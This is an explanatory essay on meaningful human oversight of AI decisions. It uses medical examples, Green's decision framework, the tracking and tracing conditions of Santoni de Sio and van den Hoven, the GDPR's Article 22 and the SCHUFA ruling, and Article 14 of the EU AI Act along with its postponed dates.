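Suppose two 82-year-old men have slow-growing tumours, and an AI correctly predicts that surgery would give patients like them eight more months on average and leave one in four incontinent. One might accept that risk to see his granddaughter married, while the other might refuse it. Neither would be making an error, and a more accurate AI could not settle the matter for them.

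This is the best argument for having a person decide every case, but it applies only to decisions that depend on what a particular person values. It also supports giving the final say to the patient, not the doctor. It doesn't justify the doctor overruling the AI on whether the tumour is malignant, because that is a question of fact.

Other choices among values apply to everyone at once. A cancer screening programme has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer it finds. A health authority can make that choice once, in public, and an AI system can then apply it to every scan. For such choices, people need authority over the goal but not over each result.

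A machine can still influence a value judgement that is left to a person. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and other people gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. The man with the tumour might therefore do well to tell his doctor what matters to him before he sees a recommendation.

Green sorts decisions by how trustworthy tests show the algorithm to be, given the stakes, and by how much discretion the decision requires, meaning judgement about individual circumstances and conflicting goals. He does not conclude that people should always decide.

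| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, with the algorithm involved only as far as research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm involved only as far as research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Green warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. The table is harder to use when one case contains two kinds of decision. For example, finding a tumour needs little discretion but choosing the treatment needs a lot, so a hospital could let a well-tested AI read the scan and leave the choice of treatment to the patient.

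Green would also have people make an important decision earlier. Under what he calls institutional oversight, a government agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it as the agency proposes, and then get public approval before using it. His model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. A council may understand a system poorly when it votes, so a single approval isn't enough. Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring how their staff use the algorithm, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

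### Repeated errors and new conditions

Different doctors make different mistakes, whereas every copy of an AI system tends to make the same ones. Suppose the system misreads the scans of patients with a rare implant, about one patient in 500. If 100 hospitals use it and each scans 5,000 patients a year, the fault affects 1,000 patients a year. A patient who asks another hospital for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer from the same system. Repeated errors can also fall on one group. Green notes that the Detroit police adopted technology known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

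A reviewer who checks every scan can catch some of these errors, but she will struggle to spot the pattern. If she reads 1,000 scans a year, she will see about two patients with the implant. Someone who compares results across all 100 hospitals could find the fault and send every such patient to a radiologist. The danger of repeated errors is therefore mainly a reason to give people the authority to monitor a system and restrict its use. A person should decide individual cases when the system is known to get that kind of case wrong.

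An AI that beats doctors in a trial may do worse elsewhere. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It seemed to make no mistakes, but it was relying on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Google Flu Trends had a related problem, because the world changed after its early success.

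Checking every case works well when people find the task easy, as with the husky, where anyone who looked would notice the mistake. It works less well for scans that the AI normally reads better than the doctor. When a hospital first installs the system, it makes sense for radiologists to read every scan independently, because nobody knows how accurate the AI will be on that hospital's patients and equipment. Later, they could read a random tenth without seeing the AI's answers. At a hospital with 5,000 scans a year, those 500 readings might reveal a large fall in accuracy but not a small one. They would also give radiologists some of the unaided practice they need to keep their skill.

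Uncertainty about the AI's accuracy is therefore a reason for people to decide every case at first and a sample of cases later. People also need permanent authority to withdraw the system. If the hospital never measures the AI's accuracy on its own patients, it has no good reason to believe that the AI decides better.

### Ten seconds and a signature

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in the debate about autonomous weapons, though policymakers could not say exactly what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions a system must meet to be under such control, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility in which responsibility depends on whether a person's decisions respond to reasons and whether the process behind them is her own.

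The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people who work with it, to behave differently when the relevant human reasons, or the facts those reasons depend on, are different. The program that looked for snow fails this test, because changing the animal would not have changed its answer.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to recognise that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects.

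Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that being "in the loop" is not enough, since someone may press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They also think a system could remain under human control even if nobody makes a decision when it acts.

Suppose an AI recommends a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat, and a clinician signs the prescription ten seconds later. The day before, the patient told a nurse that she had fallen twice that month. The falls are a reason to reconsider, because a blood thinner makes bleeding from an injury more dangerous.

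One way to apply the tracking condition is to ask what would have happened if the patient had not fallen. If the AI takes the nurse's note into account, its recommendation can respond to the falls even if the clinician thinks about nothing during her ten seconds. But if the AI does not receive the note and the clinician has no time to open it, the patient gets the same prescription whether or not she has fallen, so the decision does not respond to the falls even though the clinician signs it.

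The tracing condition can also fail when no one person both understands the AI's limits and recognises their own responsibility for its use. The clinician knows that the patient will hold her responsible, but she may not know that the AI ignores nurses' notes. The medical director may know this but assume that clinicians read the notes themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap in the military, where programmers may know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders who overestimate the weapon.

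The hospital could meet the tracing condition by telling the clinician about the missing notes and giving her time to read them. Alternatively, the director could accept responsibility for using the AI without the notes, but the prescription would still not respond to the falls. If neither happens and the hospital keeps allowing ten seconds per signature, it puts the clinician in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

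The clinician may still deserve some blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty, and that designers must make such a check possible. By the same reasoning, a clinician who never asked what the AI reads shares responsibility for the prescription. If she asked and the hospital would not tell her, the hospital bears much more of the responsibility.

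The two conditions do not guarantee good decisions. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can also disagree about whose reasons a system should track. An insurer's wish for a cheaper drug, for example, is a human reason too. A hospital applying the tracking condition has to say whose reasons count, and for a prescription the patient's should come first.

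### What European law requires

On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. European Union law is more specific about what this control involves.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, they have explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

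That reading comes from the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman identified as OQ took legal action over her score after a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the bank had made the decision.

The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led lenders to refuse in almost all cases. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court also said that counting only the bank's final step as a decision would leave a gap in legal protection.

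The ruling narrows the loophole that Green described, since a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone else sign off on the result. But it doesn't settle how a reviewer can show that she really decides. Green notes that official guidance on the GDPR treats agreeing with an algorithm too often as a sign that the decision is solely automated. If a program is right 98 times in 100, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98 times. To make her look more independent, her employer would have to encourage her to overrule correct answers. What she read, and whether she considered facts that the program lacked, would be better evidence than how often she disagreed.

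The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the EU AI Act's oversight rule, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This category excludes most everyday office assistants. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any situation, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

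Article 14 therefore gives people the power to override any output but does not generally require them to decide every case. The exception is when AI identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule for policing and border control, so it might not apply to a case like the Detroit arrest.

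An organisation may want to limit overrides to cases where the reviewer can name a fact that the system lacked. This restriction may conflict with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", although it also says that oversight measures should be appropriate and proportionate. Regulators or courts will have to settle whether the restriction is lawful.

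The AI Act's provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because awareness alone does not stop people from relying too much on a machine, as the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The company that sells a hospital its AI can warn clinicians about automation bias, but the hospital decides how long they have to review each recommendation.

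Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that include, according to National Law Review, employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

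Regulators will also need a way to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. The hospital whose clinicians sign off within ten seconds could pass a checklist, as long as it has trained them and the override button works. An experiment that planted errors in the AI's recommendations would show how many the clinicians caught.
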